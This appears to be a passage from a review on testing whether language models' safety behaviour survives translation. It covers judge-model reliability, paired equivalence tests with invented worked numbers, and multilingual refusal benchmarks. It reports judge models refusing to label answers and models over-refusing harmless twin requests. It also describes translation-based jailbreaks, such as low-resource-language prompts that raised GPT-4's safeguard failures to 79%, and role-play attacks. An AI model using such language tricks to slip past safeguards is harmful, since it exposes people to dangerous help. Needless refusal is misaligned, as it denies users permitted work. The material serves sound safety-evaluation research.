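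More careful methods greatly reduce translation errors. LinguaSafe, another benchmark in the review, combined machine translation with adaptation by a language model and human corrections. This reduced the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

A correct translation may still be unlike anything people would type. IndoSafety found that models that seemed safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. No translation score would have revealed this, because the formal prompts had nothing wrong with them.

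### How closely judge models agree with people

Once the chatbot has answered, someone has to label the answer. Researchers usually compare a judge model's labels with human ones by means of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

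Lee and colleagues used kappa to choose judges for their benchmark. Two people answered 1,489 yes-or-no questions about models' responses, such as whether a response named a specific method of attack, and agreed on 94.0%. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa was (0.94 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.874 using unrounded figures.

The researchers then compared 14 judge models with the human labels for each version of the prompts. People had translated the Korean version, so poor machine translation can't explain the results. The table shows kappa for five of the judges.

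| Judge model | English | Translated Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.804 | 0.648 |
| o4-mini | 0.758 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.716 | 0.659 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.711 | 0.681 |
| Kanana 2 | 0.668 | 0.671 |

Thirteen of the 14 judges agreed less with people in translated Korean than in English. The exception was Kanana 2, a Korean model, whose result barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge in English but seventh in Korean, so testing judges only in English would not have identified the best one for Korean.

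These figures rest on about 97 tasks, so small differences between judges could be due to chance. The human kappa of 0.874 covers all versions of the prompts together, so people may also have agreed less in Korean. Language may not be the only influence, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.700 on English prompts with Korean institutions and places, well below its result for the original English. However, those prompts cover only tasks with local references, so the two sets of tasks differ.

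Some judges also refused to give verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 without its reasoning mode judged only 77.4% of the responses and refused the rest. ChatGPT similarly refused to translate SafetyBench. Models trained to avoid harmful material still avoid it when researchers use them as tools.

If the answers the judge refuses to rate are mostly harmful, leaving them out makes the chatbot look safer. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge refuses to rate 226 answers, including 120 of the harmful ones. The remaining 774 include 80 harmful answers, so the unsafe-response rate appears to be about 10% when it is really 20%.

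To reduce these problems, Lee and colleagues combined three judges and took the majority verdict. They tried all 2,024 possible trios of 24 judge configurations. The best trio for the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882 on those prompts but 0.754 on Korean prompts with Korean references. They instead chose a trio of Korean, American and Chinese models that gave a verdict on every response and scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on all four versions. They selected and scored this trio on the same tasks, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

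An imperfect judge can still get the direction of a difference between languages right. *ROK-FORTRESS* mainly found that most models gave less harmful answers in Korean. The difference was in the same direction when people labelled the answers, but it was statistically significant for only two of the five models in that check.

Specialised safety classifiers can fail much more badly. These are smaller models that companies use as filters and researchers use as cheap judges. In Mustafa and Wu's results from Singapore, the classifier WildGuard reached an F1 of about 79% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but about 2% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from about 67% on Singlish to almost zero on Chinese. If a classifier missed nearly all harmful Tamil text, any chatbot it judged would look safe in Tamil.

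Other classifiers instead flag too much text as toxic. In a 28-language benchmark that Mustafa and Wu also reviewed, Google's small Gemma 2B model labelled up to 40% of harmless texts as toxic.

Agreement among human annotators also varies by language, and it is not always lower for low-resource languages. In a hate-speech exercise covering four languages, annotators agreed more about Bodo, a low-resource language of north-eastern India, than about English. The organisers attribute the good results in Bodo partly to how they built the dataset.

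### How a judge can create a difference

A little arithmetic shows why unequal accuracy matters. Let p be the true unsafe-response rate, a the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and b the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The rate the researcher sees is then:

observed rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 9.5% + 1.8%, or 11.3%. In Swahili, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%, so the measured rate is 8% + 9%, or 17%. The researcher would report that the chatbot gives harmful answers about 50% more often in Swahili, even though the true rate is the same in both languages.

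False alarms do most of the damage here because harmless answers are so much more common. But if people label a sample of answers in each language, the researcher can estimate a and b and correct the result:

p = (observed rate − b) ÷ (a − b)

For Swahili, that is (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), which gives the true 10%. A correction estimated in English would not work for Swahili, so each language needs its own sample. The sample also has to contain enough harmful answers to estimate a, and a model that usually refuses can produce too few.

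### Translating answers before judging them

Many researchers translate answers from low-resource languages into English before judging them. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this changes the results. They gave six models 105 harmful requests in Zulu and Yoruba. A judge model, Mistral Large, labelled each answer twice, first as written and then after Google Translate had translated it into English.

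The unsafe-response rate fell in all 12 combinations of model and language when the answers were translated before being judged. In Yoruba, it dropped from 41.9% to 14.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.5% to zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the six models, the rate for the original answers was about 17% in Zulu and 31% in Yoruba, compared with about 12% and 11% after translation. A researcher who judged the original answers would conclude that models are much less safe in Yoruba than in Zulu, but would see hardly any difference after translating them.

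The judge also recorded whether each answer showed that the model recognised the request's purpose. In Zulu, the share of answers that did rose from 51.4% to 96.2% for GPT-4o but fell from 81.9% to 60.0% for Qwen3-Max.

The increase for GPT-4o may have little to do with translation. The judge was instructed to count a bare "I can't help with that" in English as a sign that the model had understood the request. For Zulu and Yoruba, the instructions required the answer to state what the request was about. The same short refusal could therefore count as understanding once it was translated into English, but not in the original Zulu or Yoruba.

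The drop in harmful answers has two possible explanations. Google Translate may have blurred the details that made the answers dangerous, in which case anyone reading them through output translation would lose those details too. Or the judge may have misinterpreted the Zulu and Yoruba and rated harmless answers as harmful. Jiang and colleagues did not have two people label these answers independently, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

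They did so for answers to requests in Toki Pona, a constructed language with a very small vocabulary. For four of the six models, the judge's unsafe-response rate was higher than the share of answers that at least one of the two people considered harmful. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge labeled 56.2% of answers harmful, while the two people together labeled at most 41.0% harmful. This makes misreading more plausible for Zulu and Yoruba too, but the evidence is weak because Toki Pona is deliberately vague and the two people often disagreed with each other, with kappas for harmfulness between 0.33 and 0.66.

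### What each tool can certify

None of these tools can certify by itself that a refusal, a warning or a moral verdict survived translation. Each supports a narrower claim.

| Tool | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MQM marking by a linguist | This text contains no error that the linguist noticed | Whether a second linguist would agree, and whether local people would write or understand it that way |
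| COMET with a reference | The translation is probably close to the reference | Whether the reference is right, and whether a "not" or "probably" survived |
| Quality estimation | The translation looks plausible, with low scores showing where to check first | Whether a fluent translation has changed the meaning |
| Back-translation | The main content survived two translations | Distinctions that one language doesn't make, and which translation caused a mismatch |
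| Judge model | The labels are usable in languages where people have checked them | Whether a gap between languages is real if the judge is less accurate in one of them |

A bilingual reader can settle more by checking only the features that must stay the same. For the coated seed, the reader need only check whether the Swahili still includes the warning to the farmer not to eat it. Researchers can check every text this way when the test is small. In a large one, they can check a random sample in each language, plus every item on which the model's behaviour seems to have flipped.

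## How a paired test of equivalence works, with worked numbers

Once the labels are reliable, a researcher can check whether a model refuses as often in translated use as in English. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two rates are the same, though it is commonly reported that way, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

Medical researchers often made this mistake in the 1990s. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant.

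Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed language model, one shrunk to make it cheaper to run, was equivalent to the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often models refused. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated gap between the two languages in the effect they were studying was 0.0 points. But the 95% interval for that gap ran from −4.9 to 5.4 points, so they did not conclude that the two languages were equivalent.

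### Flips and the paired table

In a paired test, the model receives the same requests in both conditions, and the researcher compares the answers request by request. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical study with the same design, in which each stroke patient has one ward round by video and another in person on the same day. Differences between patients then can't explain a difference between the two kinds of visit.

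The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 500 harmful requests in English, and people write a Swahili version of each. A service translates the Swahili requests into English for the model and translates its replies back into Swahili. The model refuses 470 of the English originals and 460 of the requests translated from Swahili.

| | Refuses in translated use | Does not refuse in translated use | Total |
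|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in English | 445 | 25 | 470 |
| Does not refuse in English | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The flips are the 25 requests that the model refuses only in English (b) and the 15 that it refuses only in translated use (c). With n requests in total:

net drop = (b − c) ÷ n = (25 − 15) ÷ 500 = 2 percentage points

flip rate = (b + c) ÷ n = (25 + 15) ÷ 500 = 8%

The drop looks small because the 15 gained refusals offset 15 of the 25 lost ones, but a gained refusal doesn't undo the harm from a lost one. If the model now writes the bean farmer's forged letter, its new refusal to help someone else with a different fraud doesn't help her neighbour.

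*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting flips after finding that compressed models could change 5% or more of their answers while their accuracy moved by 2% or less. Singh later compared 1,707 pairs of test results and mostly found the same pattern. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

### McNemar's test

If translation has no effect on the overall refusal rate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this fact to detect damage to compressed models. The 40 flips in the example should then split roughly 20 to 20, like heads and tails in 40 coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

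χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5

This gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that if translation made no difference overall, about 11% of such tests would still produce a split at least this uneven. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant. The calculation doesn't use the 460 requests that had the same outcome in both conditions.

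The test has several versions, and the choice between them can matter when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children in which the standard version gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact version 0.070. They advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences, and recommend either the standard version or a modified exact version called mid-p. In the invented example, the standard version gives 0.11, mid-p 0.12 and the exact version 0.15, so all three lead to the same conclusion.

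Suppose the researcher had tried only 50 requests, and the model had lost five refusals and gained one. Refusals would have fallen by 8 points, four times as much as in the larger test, but the p-value would still be about 0.10. Anyone who treated a non-significant result as proof of equivalence could pass almost any system by testing it on very few requests.

### The margin and the two one-sided tests

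Before collecting answers for an equivalence test, the researcher chooses an equivalence margin, m, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The test assumes that the true difference is at least m, rather than zero as in a standard test. The researcher concludes that the difference is smaller than m only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption.

Testing for equivalence takes two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the data rule out a drop of m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of m or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can call the conditions equivalent within ±m.

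Both tests use the standard error, which measures how much the drop, d, would vary from one set of 500 requests to another. The variance formula in Hengelbrock and colleagues' paper gives:

SE = √{[(b + c) ÷ n − d²] ÷ n} = √[(0.08 − 0.0004) ÷ 500] = 0.0126

Equivalence requires both of these results to exceed 1.645:

(m − d) ÷ SE and (m + d) ÷ SE

With a 3-point margin, the two test statistics are 0.79 and 3.96, so the equivalence test fails. With a 5-point margin, they are 2.38 and 5.55, so it passes.

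A 90% confidence interval leads to the same verdicts and is easier to read:

d ± 1.645 × SE = 2.0 ± 2.1 points, or about −0.1 to 4.1

Equivalence holds if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. The upper end, 4.1, is above 3 but below 5. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

Failing the equivalence test at a 3-point margin doesn't show that translated use is more than 3 points worse. The interval includes both zero and 4, so the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs more requests. With 5,000 requests and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 2.7 points, and equivalence would hold at the 3-point margin. McNemar's statistic would rise to 25, which is highly significant. The two results would be compatible because the drop would be real but smaller than the margin.

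Singh gives a formula for the number of items to plan for when the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate ÷ m²

For a flip rate of 8% and a 3-point margin, this comes to 550 requests. With that many, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%, not the 80% Singh describes. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance of passing both to 80% and the number of requests to about 760. If the true drop is 2 points, it is only 1 point from the margin, and the researcher needs about 4,900 requests.

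When only a drop matters, the researcher can leave out the test for a rise, which turns the equivalence test into a non-inferiority test. For refusals, it is safer to keep both tests, because a large rise may mean that the model no longer understands the requests or has begun to refuse harmless ones too.

### Who should set the margin

The choice between a margin of 3 points and one of 5 decided the result of the example, and real studies are just as sensitive to the margin. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin could greatly change how many comparisons passed. In *NOLLI* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues set a margin of 10 points before comparing models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. The differences ranged from −2.7 to 5.0 points and met that standard, but the model with the 5-point difference could not have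 passed at a margin of 5.

Medicine has no simple rule for choosing the margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) recommends combining earlier evidence with clinical judgement. Researchers can ask patients and clinicians what the smallest meaningful difference would be, or look at which differences their field has treated as important. A review of drug trials, *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, warns that a difference smaller than the margin can still matter to a patient, and asks researchers to justify their choice of margin in advance.

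A developer who wants to advertise a translated service has a reason to prefer a wide margin, and a wide margin can look small when it is given in percentage points. In the example, the model fails to refuse 6% of harmful requests in English. An increase of 5 points would make that 11%, nearly twice as many.

Users don't always bear the risk either. If the model forges the letter, the farmer gets the seed and her neighbour loses it. A regulator or an independent safety body is therefore better placed than the developer or the users to set the margin for harmful requests, and it could set a smaller one for weapons than for petty fraud. Over-refusal mostly harms users, so farmers and the organisations that serve them should have the main say in how much is tolerable.

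### Finding where refusals are lost

A 2-point drop between English and translated use doesn't show which translation caused it. The researcher can learn more by measuring refusals at intermediate points. These figures continue the invented example.

| Condition | What the model reads | Who judges the answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | The original English | A judge working in English | 94.0% |
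| Input translation | Machine English made from the human-written Swahili | The same judge, in English | 92.8% |
| Input and output translation | The same machine English | Native readers, in Swahili | 92.0% |
| Direct use | The human-written Swahili | Native readers, in Swahili | 89.0% |

The drop from 94.0% to 92.8% measures the effect of replacing the original English with English translated back from Swahili. Machine translation errors contribute to the drop, but so do any changes people made when writing the Swahili versions. Someone who reads both languages can compare the texts to distinguish the translation errors from those changes. Some of the drop may also be chance, because the model has to answer again.

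The fall from 92.8% to 92.0% happens when the output is translated. The model doesn't run again at this step, so chance variation in its answers can't explain the fall. But the judge changes along with the language, and judges make different errors in different languages. If bilingual readers also labeled the English answers, their labels would show whether a refusal was lost in translation or the judges disagreed.

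Direct use is an alternative route rather than the next step in the sequence. Its 89.0% is 3 points below translated use, so in this example the translator preserves refusals that the model would not make in Swahili. The gap has no single cause, because direct use changes the language the model reads and writes and also removes translator errors. A researcher who tested only direct use would report a 5-point loss, while people using the translated service experience a 2-point loss.

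The share of that 2-point loss attributed to each translation step depends on the order in which the researcher adds them. In the original order, input translation accounted for 1.2 points and output translation for 0.8. Suppose the researcher instead adds output translation first. The service translates the model's answers to the original English requests into Swahili, and native readers count 92.6% of them as refusals. Output translation now appears to account for 1.4 points, leaving 0.6 for input translation. The total is the same, but output translation now appears to cause more of the loss than input translation.

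This happens when either translation alone is enough to lose the same refusal. The researcher then attributes the loss to whichever translation was added first, because the second can't lose the refusal again. Zhou and colleagues found a similar overlap in real data when they translated two parts of each harmful request into Spanish. With DeepSeek's model, translating both parts lowered refusals by 4.7 points less than the sum of the two separate effects. Researchers should therefore report both orders, with a paired table for each comparison. Even then, each step in the example produces a net change of only a few requests, too few to attribute the loss to either translator with confidence.

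Comparing each condition only with the one before it creates another problem, which Axelsson calls "biocreep". With a 4-point margin and a large enough test, translated use would pass against English, and direct use would pass against translated use, even though direct use is 5 points below English. Every condition therefore needs its own comparison with the English original.

### Controls

A model that refused everything would pass the test on harmful requests. To catch over-refusal, a researcher can write a harmless twin of each harmful request in similar words. In the twin of the farmer's request, she might want a letter in her own name, with her own signature, claiming her own share of seed. The researcher then uses a separate paired table and margin for the twins.

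Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built such twins in up to 60 languages. They removed the harmful words from a request, translated the remaining template, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The second figure may overstate its mistaken refusals, since human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time. People should therefore check that the harmless twins are harmless before counting a refusal as a mistake.

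Models can also give different answers to the same request, so some flips have nothing to do with translation. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time in both conditions, two answers, one from each condition, will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A hundred such requests would produce about 18 flips, nearly half of the 40 in the example.

Running the unchanged English condition twice shows how many flips to expect by chance, which *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) calls the noise floor. The noise floor can be high. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the options in multiple-choice questions with repeating the same questions, and reordering clearly changed more answers for only one model.

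Collecting several answers to each request reduces the noise. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected ten answers per request and found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. A noise floor measured in English may therefore be too low for Swahili, so the researcher should also do repeat runs in Swahili. Ten answers to one request still count as one request in the analysis, so the researcher calculates the share of refusals for each request in each condition and compares those shares.

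Some answers are empty, which makes them neither refusals nor help. Zhou and colleagues treated these as missing. Counting ten of them as non-refusals would have inflated two of their results by 1.0 and 1.5 points, which is large compared with a 3-point margin. Leaving them out can also mislead if, for example, a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous requests. A cautious researcher reports how many answers are missing in each condition, then repeats the test twice, first counting all of them as refusals and then counting none of them as refusals.

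A length limit can also cut answers off partway. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that a limit of 768 tokens cut off more answers in languages other than English, many of which use scripts that need more tokens for the same text. This matters little for refusals, which usually come in the first sentences, but it makes harmful answers look less harmful. Zhou and colleagues used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off fewer than 1% of answers.

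Finally, a model may fail to help because it didn't understand. If the translation turns "dawa" into "drugs" and the model replies with general facts about medicine, it hasn't given dangerous advice, but it hasn't refused either. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used separate labels for refusals, misunderstandings, vague answers and harmful answers. Such misunderstandings can be rare. Zhang and colleagues found them in 2.2% of cases when they checked the Grok models, the only family that showed signs of the problem.

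Dropping every request that the model misunderstood would remove part of the effect under study, because translation itself affects which requests the model understands. It would also leave an unusual set of requests. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to restate each request, it recovered both main parts 70.4% of the time. They kept the full set for their main result and analysed the understood requests separately, as an extra check.

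### Graded answers on honesty and values

Refusal can be a yes-or-no outcome, but honesty often comes in degrees. For graded answers, the researcher subtracts the English score from the translated score for each question, then calculates the mean of these differences, D, and their standard deviation, s. The 90% interval for n questions is approximately:

D ± 1.645 × s ÷ √n

In another invented example, native readers of each language rate how likely rain sounds in 200 forecasts, from 0 to 100. The translated forecasts score 2 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 14. The interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the test again fails to show equivalence at a margin of 3 points but shows it at 5.

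The margin now depends on the scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points for 100-point ratings of translations, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of sound-adjusting software, used 0.25 points on a 5-point scale. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have given 0.44. For a forecast, a better guide is how large a change would lead a farmer to plant on a different day.

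Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as they did in the net drop. If translation made 100 forecasts sound 20 points more certain and the other 100 sound 20 points less certain, the mean difference would be zero. The interval would be about −2.3 to 2.3, so translation would pass the test with a 3-point margin even though it had changed every forecast by 20 points. The researcher should also report how many answers changed by more than an agreed amount, which is the equivalent of the flip rate for graded answers.

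Turning grades into yes-or-no labels makes the analysis simpler but loses detail. Zhang and colleagues scored safety from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and 5 as safe, so a fall from 4 to 3 counts as a flip but an equally large fall from 5 to 4 does not.

Value judgments need a larger table, because an answer about the job in Nairobi might favour going, favour staying or take no side. The Stuart–Maxwell test, an extension of McNemar's test, checks whether the overall shares of these verdicts differ between conditions. Readers can separately rate how firm each answer is on a scale. Repeated sampling is especially important here, because a model whose answers to a dilemma are evenly split may give a different verdict each time.

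The margin should also depend on which conditions the researcher compares. It can be close to zero for output translation, which should never reverse a verdict. People disagree about whether verdicts in English should match those from direct use in Swahili, so for that comparison, reporting the size of the difference and its interval is more useful than reporting a pass or a fail.

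## Refusal rates on translated prompts

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from giving a model the same harmful requests in English and in translation, then comparing the rates of unsafe responses. These tests approximate direct use, where people write to the model in their own language. If a service translated the bean farmer's request into English first, the model's English rate would be the better guide, though it would not account for any changes introduced in translation.

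Early tests, in 2023, found large differences in refusal rates between languages in the best models of the time. By 2026, most leading models showed almost no difference on the same prompts, although several other models still showed differences.

### MultiJail and XSafety

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of harmful English prompts that people translated into nine languages: three with plenty of text (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three with less (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three with little (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The researchers tried the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the "unintentional" scenario, the model received only the translated prompt, as it would from someone writing in their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, the user was deliberately trying to get round the safeguards.

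Google Translate translated each answer into English, and GPT-4 labelled it safe, unsafe or invalid. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the finding that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even without hostile intent. It also recounts the best-known result of the period. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the failure rate of GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

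MultiJail's judging had two weaknesses: GPT-4 judged its own answers, and it judged them in translation. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, translating answers before judging them lowered the unsafe-response rate. If translation had the same effect in MultiJail's 2023 tests, the real difference between languages may have been larger than reported.

XSafety, which *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced in the same month, covers ten languages including English. It has 14 sets of 200 prompts: seven on ordinary safety topics, six that use instructions designed to trick a model, and one on everyday physical safety. Professional translators proofread the machine translations twice, at a cost of $3,000, and could adapt the wording where a literal version didn't suit the language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that more than 99% passed in a check of a random tenth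 of the 28,000 prompts. Lee and colleagues list XSafety and M-ALERT, a 2025 test set in five European languages, among studies showing that safeguards transfer poorly from one language to another. M-ALERT is evidence that the problem isn't limited to obscure languages.

The self-distillation paper took all its multilingual training prompts from XSafety. A model trained on these prompts will probably refuse them more readily, so its XSafety score is a poor measure of how it handles new requests. MultiJail has been public for just as long, so some of the improvement since 2023 could come from developers training on it or on very similar prompts.

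### The same prompts in 2026

As a side test to their Korean benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave MultiJail to 13 newer models in ten languages and collected 81,900 answers. The unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, which here included English. The low-resource rate was about 1.1 times the high-resource rate, down from about three times in earlier results.

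The table groups the models by the gap, in percentage points. A positive number means more unsafe answers in low-resource languages.

| Gap | Models |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.1 | Qwen 3, Kimi K2, Llama 4, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 0.0 to 0.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 2 9B |
| 2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 8.8 to 9.4 | Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B |
| 17.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |

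Three of these models account for all of the overall gap of 2.3 points, and the other ten average −0.2. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) reached a similar result for commercial systems. They translated harmful prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, tried them on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, and found that a single translated prompt was ineffective.

A model with a small gap between languages can still be unsafe. Across the 13 models, more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in the high-resource languages, and some models were about equally unsafe in every language.

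Model size alone doesn't explain which models have the problem, since Mistral Large 3 has it despite being large, and Gemma 2 9B is small but had a gap of only 0.7. Age may matter as well. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 or 2026, but Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3.5 came out in 2024. These are the three smallest models in the comparison and also among the oldest, so the figures can't separate the effect of size from that of age.

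Other details of the re-run are also inconsistent. The paper puts every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 1 point of zero, but lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8. It marks the 1.5-point gap for Qwen 3 as statistically significant but not the 17.4-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B, although both are based on a similar number of answers.

The p-value for the overall gap, 0.24, is the most puzzling figure. If the answers were spread evenly, there were 24,570 in low-resource languages and 32,760 in high-resource ones. Treating each answer as independent gives a standard error of:

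√[(0.245 × 0.755 ÷ 24,570) + (0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 32,760)] = 0.0036

A gap of 0.023 is more than six times as large, so the p-value should be far below 0.001. A p-value of 0.24 would fit about 930 answers in each group. The researchers may have averaged over the models before running the test, which would make sense because 13 models' answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

The choice affects what the re-run can show. A p-value of 0.24 implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.9 to 5.5 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence at a margin of 3 points or even 5. If the answers were independent, the interval would run from 1.7 to 2.9 points, which excludes zero but lies within the 3-point margin. A prompt-by-prompt comparison for each model would be more informative than either interval, especially as the average describes so few of the models.

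### Studies that still find a gap

*Lost in Translation* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper decline. Its test set, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts with translations into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada. Half the prompts are attacks that use devices such as role-play or disguised wording, and the rest raise realistic problems such as hate speech and misinformation. Students fluent in each language corrected draft translations from NLLB, a translation model built for low-resource languages. Three open models answered every prompt, and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, recorded whether each of the 5,040 answers was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

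Averaged over the three models, the unsafe-response rate was 4.7% in English and between 6.1% and 22.0% in the other five languages. The mean for those five was 14.0%, about three times the English rate, even though people had checked the translations.

The paper's claim that the average refusal rate fell by more than half is weaker, because it compares the Indic languages with an English rate of 82.7% from a different study, by Derner and Batistič. In Shukla and colleagues' own English test, the models refused 39.3% of prompts. The mean for the five Indic languages was 31.6%, so refusals fell by about a fifth. They fell by nearly half in two of the languages and rose slightly in two others. The two English baselines have very different refusal rates but the same unsafe-response rate, 4.7%, possibly because of a copying error.

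Many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked in Kannada for help with a scam, one model replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood. This gave the user no dangerous help, but the model hadn't recognised the request as dangerous. In other cases, the model wrote something harmful and a separate filter blocked it.

This grey area made up 56.0% of the English answers and between 48.9% and 59.9% of those in the other languages. English was near the middle of the range, so Shukla and colleagues' figures don't support their presentation of the grey area as a breakdown that comes with distance from English.

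The three models also differed so much that their average describes none of them well, as with the MultiJail re-run. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused more than two-thirds of the requests on average and rarely wrote anything harmful, while Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses more than 45% of the time in two of the languages. Qwen3 32B seldom refused, but its rate of harmful answers was moderate.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a smaller test that gives clearer evidence about a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Gaikwad used NLLB to translate 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The whole experiment ran on one laptop in about two hours.

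Gaikwad left out 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so counting those requests would have made it look safer in Yoruba for a reason unrelated to refusal. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of the other five languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%, one-sided p = 0.0013).

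The test treated five translations of the same 75 requests as 375 independent requests. A paired comparison avoids this problem. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, so every unsafe answer in another language is a flip from safe to unsafe, and there are no flips the other way. For a single language, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.025 for five flips and 0.005 for eight. Most of the statistical evidence therefore holds, even with so few requests.

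The labels are a bigger worry because a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, judged the answers and no speaker of the five languages checked its labels, a gap Gaikwad acknowledges. A classifier that made no mistakes in English but wrongly flagged about one in 11 harmless answers in other languages would have produced the same result even if no answer was unsafe. Translation noise seems less important, because keeping only the requests on which two translators largely agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 points.

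Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported for GPT-4, and suggests that safety training has fixed many of the early failures. Some improvement is plausible, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure it, because they come from different models, prompts, languages and judges.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less when they test the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 17.4 points, and Gaikwad found one of 9.3 points with other prompts, another translator and a partly different set of languages. The MultiJail re-run looks reassuring mainly because it includes many leading commercial models, which neither Gaikwad nor Shukla and colleagues tested.

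Neuwinger and colleagues ran translated harmful prompts on eight open models and found that the rate of unsafe answers varied widely between models. In nine of the languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Basque and Belarusian, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.3% unsafe answers and never exceeded 0.6%. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 16.1% on the same prompts, ranging from 7.8% to 25.8%. In another family of models, version 1.5 averaged 2.5%, while the original averaged 11.5%. The two versions are the same size, so the improvement evidently came from training.

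The order of the languages also changed from model to model. Olmo gave the fewest unsafe answers in a language that was the second worst of the nine for three of the other models. A developer therefore can't apply a list of "risky" languages from a study of one model to another model.

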